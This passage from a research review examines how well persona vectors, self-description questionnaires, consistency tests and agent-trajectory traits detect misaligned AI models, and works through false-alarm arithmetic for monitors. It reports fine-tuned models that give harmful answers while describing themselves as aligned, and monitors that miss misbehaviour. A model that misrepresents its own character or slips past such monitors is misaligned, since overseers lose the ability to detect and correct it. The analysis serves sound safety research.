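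Other studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on how stable the directions are. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted "evil" vectors from early versions of a model and used them to steer its later, instruction-tuned version. Every vector extracted after 2.9 trillion words or word fragments of training had a statistically significant effect, so the direction seems to persist through much of a model's development. However, the size of the effect varied, from 19.9 points on a grading model's scale for a vector extracted at 6 trillion words or fragments to 7.0 points for one extracted at 13.1 trillion.

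*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard method can't extract every trait direction. The researchers recovered a missing direction by using a vector from a related, fine-tuned version of the model. They leave open whether their results hold for other models and after fine-tuning, as a monitor would require.

The evidence for persona features is stronger than the evidence for any particular monitor. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm in four open models, and weakened features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. This supports OpenAI's proposed explanation, but steering a feature doesn't show how early it would change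 in training.

### Misaligned models that call themselves aligned

A questionnaire takes fewer resources than an activation monitor and doesn't require access to a model's internals. Models can fake good answers, but a developer might still hope that a model whose character had changed would describe itself differently. The six harmfully fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 32B in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* show how far a developer could rely on such self-descriptions.

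The researchers asked each version 350 questions, ten times each, on topics such as stereotypes and dangerous advice. They also gave it descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned and one clearly misaligned, and asked which it resembled more. The table's middle column shows the share of questions that got at least one harmful answer out of ten.

| Fine-tuning data | Questions with a harmful answer | Chose the misaligned description |
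|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports and bad medical advice (three models) | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The researchers call the first three models' personas coherent, because their self-descriptions match their behaviour, and the other three models' personas inverted. A warning based on which of the two descriptions a model chooses would flag three of the six models and miss the one that gave harmful answers to the most questions. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because the inverted models chose the aligned description every time.

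The inverted models also failed to recognise their own harmful answers. When the researchers showed the insecure code model one of its answers alongside an alternative, it identified its own answer 97% of the time if the answer was harmless but 14% if it was harmful. The financial advice model, by contrast, identified its harmful answers 99% of the time. Asking a model whether it would produce a particular harmful answer is therefore no more reliable than asking about its character.

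Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar but weaker pattern. The three versions trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned description 76% to 95% of the time, and the other three chose it 1% to 14% of the time.

A more sensitive questionnaire might catch some inverted models. The researchers also had the models rate themselves in several formats and combined the results into a score from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned). The original Qwen model scored 0.04, and the inverted models scored 0.28 to 0.41. An alarm set at 0.5 would miss the inverted models, but an alarm triggered by a large increase from the original score would catch them. The comparison didn't include versions fine-tuned on good advice in the same areas, so it doesn't show how many harmless models the second alarm would also flag.

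Self-ratings can also change when behaviour doesn't. In another experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned models on 600 examples of an assistant claiming to be conscious, then trained them on harmful advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the harmful advice, but gave harmful answers about as often. The same score could therefore correspond to different behaviour in models with different training histories.

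A coherent persona doesn't show that a model can observe its own character, either. A model fine-tuned to act as a malicious assistant may call itself misaligned only because a malicious assistant would. In a preliminary analysis of activations, the direction separating harmful from harmless answers was nearly at right angles to the one separating misaligned from aligned self-ratings, which supports treating self-description and conduct as separate. Classifiers trained on activations could detect harmful answers even in the inverted models, but they used activations from completed answers and so gave no advance warning.

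The consistency of a model's answers may be more informative than their content. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, four large models answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing different characters. After the models were fine-tuned on insecure code, their answers differed 55% more between characters on average, which put all four outside the range of 13 models from earlier research. Their consistency when playing the same character fell by 65%.

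Fine-tuning on insecure code also gave Qwen 2.5 32B an inverted persona, so a consistency test might catch models that a self-description test misses. Nobody has yet compared the two tests on the same models. Fine-tuning on secure code reduced consistency somewhat but left the differences between characters almost unchanged, so measuring those differences seems less likely to give a false alarm.

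### Traits in the record of an agent's actions

An agent's trajectory is the detailed record of its reasoning, messages and tool use. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for traits in these records instead of starting with a human questionnaire. They collected 345,667 trajectories from published tests and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models and 12 kinds of task.

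A language model labelled what the agent was doing at each step, and a word-counting program analysed its language. This produced 318 measures, such as how often an agent returned to planning after checking a result. Zhao and colleagues adjusted them for differences between tasks and between the software that ran the agents. They then kept the 79 measures that were stable within a task, fairly consistent across tasks and different enough between models. A factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, reduced them to six traits:

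| Trait | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step |
| Deliberate | Analyses each result before acting |
| Talkative | Writes in full sentences instead of terse notes |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with words such as "great" |
| Absolutist | Often uses words such as "never", "all" and "not" |

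None of these traits concerns ethics. The "responsible" trait measures polite and cooperative wording, which an agent could use while deceiving a customer. Someone who saw only the label might take it as a measure of ethics and choose the highest-scoring model for sensitive work.

Zhao and colleagues compared the traits with task success, release date and self-reported Big Five scores, but not with rule violations or harm. Planful models succeeded more often (a correlation of .38), and "responsible" ones less often (−.31). The Big Five scores had almost no relation to the traits. "Responsible" correlated −.20 with self-reported Agreeableness, where a positive correlation would be expected, but this result was not statistically significant.

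Their method is also likely to miss traits that appear only in rare misconduct. They sampled at most 30 trajectories for each combination of model, task and software. If an agent broke a serious rule in 1% of its runs, a sample of 30 would contain no violation about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). The measured violation rate would vary too much by chance to pass the stability test. The method is better at finding everyday habits, which could be useful if they predicted rare harm.

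This dataset could test that idea better than most earlier studies. If its 80 models counted as independent, a correlation of about .22 would be distinguishable from zero, which is close to the size of the links between traits and conduct in people. Researchers would need to label violations in a separate set of trajectories from the same models, then check whether the six traits predicted those violations better than the models' earlier violations did.

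### How many alarms would be right

Even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the time if misbehaviour is rare. Imagine 1,000 agent set-ups, each a combination of model, prompt, tools and task, of which 20 will misbehave. A classifier catches 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980. It raises 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only 16 of its 114 alarms, or 14%, are right. In general, if b is the share of set-ups that will misbehave, c the share of those that the classifier catches and f the share of the rest that it wrongly flags:

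Share of alarms that are right = b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Shutting down every flagged agent on this evidence would be unreasonable, because it would stop 98 harmless set-ups along with 16 harmful ones. The alarm is more useful for choosing which set-ups to inspect. Inspecting all 1,000 would take 50 inspections for each one that will misbehave, but inspecting only the flagged ones would take about seven.

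Whether to rely on the alarm depends on how bad the misbehaviour would be. The classifier missed four cases among the 886 set-ups it did not flag, so finding each one would take about 222 inspections. If inspections always find the problem, inspecting only the flagged set-ups makes sense when preventing one case is worth between 7 and 222 inspections. Above 222, inspecting every set-up makes sense. An agent that can transfer large sums or delete medical records could easily exceed that threshold, especially if an inspection is just an automated test.

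The monitors that Nghiem and colleagues tested look less accurate when misbehaviour is this rare. In their data, 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous, compared with 2% of the set-ups here. The next table applies the monitors' error rates to the same 1,000 set-ups, assuming the rates would be the same for agents.

| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier in the example | 16 | 98 | 14% |
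| "Evil" persona vector | 19 | 250 | 7% |
| Seven traits | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Seven traits, on Qwen 2.5 14B without recalibration | 0 | 0 | – |

The 50% figure for the seven-trait monitor is uncertain because it depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which has a 95% interval of 0.4% to 4.4%. At the low end of that interval, 83% of the alarms would be correct, and at the high end, 31%. The last row is the most worrying result in practice. A developer would notice too many false alarms, but if a monitor never raised an alarm, they couldn't tell whether it was missing misbehaviour or there was none to find.

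False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks an agent repeatedly. Suppose it checks every step of a 50-step task and has a 2% chance of a false alarm each time. If the errors were independent, 64% of well-behaved runs would trigger at least one alarm. Errors within a run are probably related, which would lower that figure, but a monitor for long tasks still needs a much lower false-alarm rate per check than a single test before deployment does.
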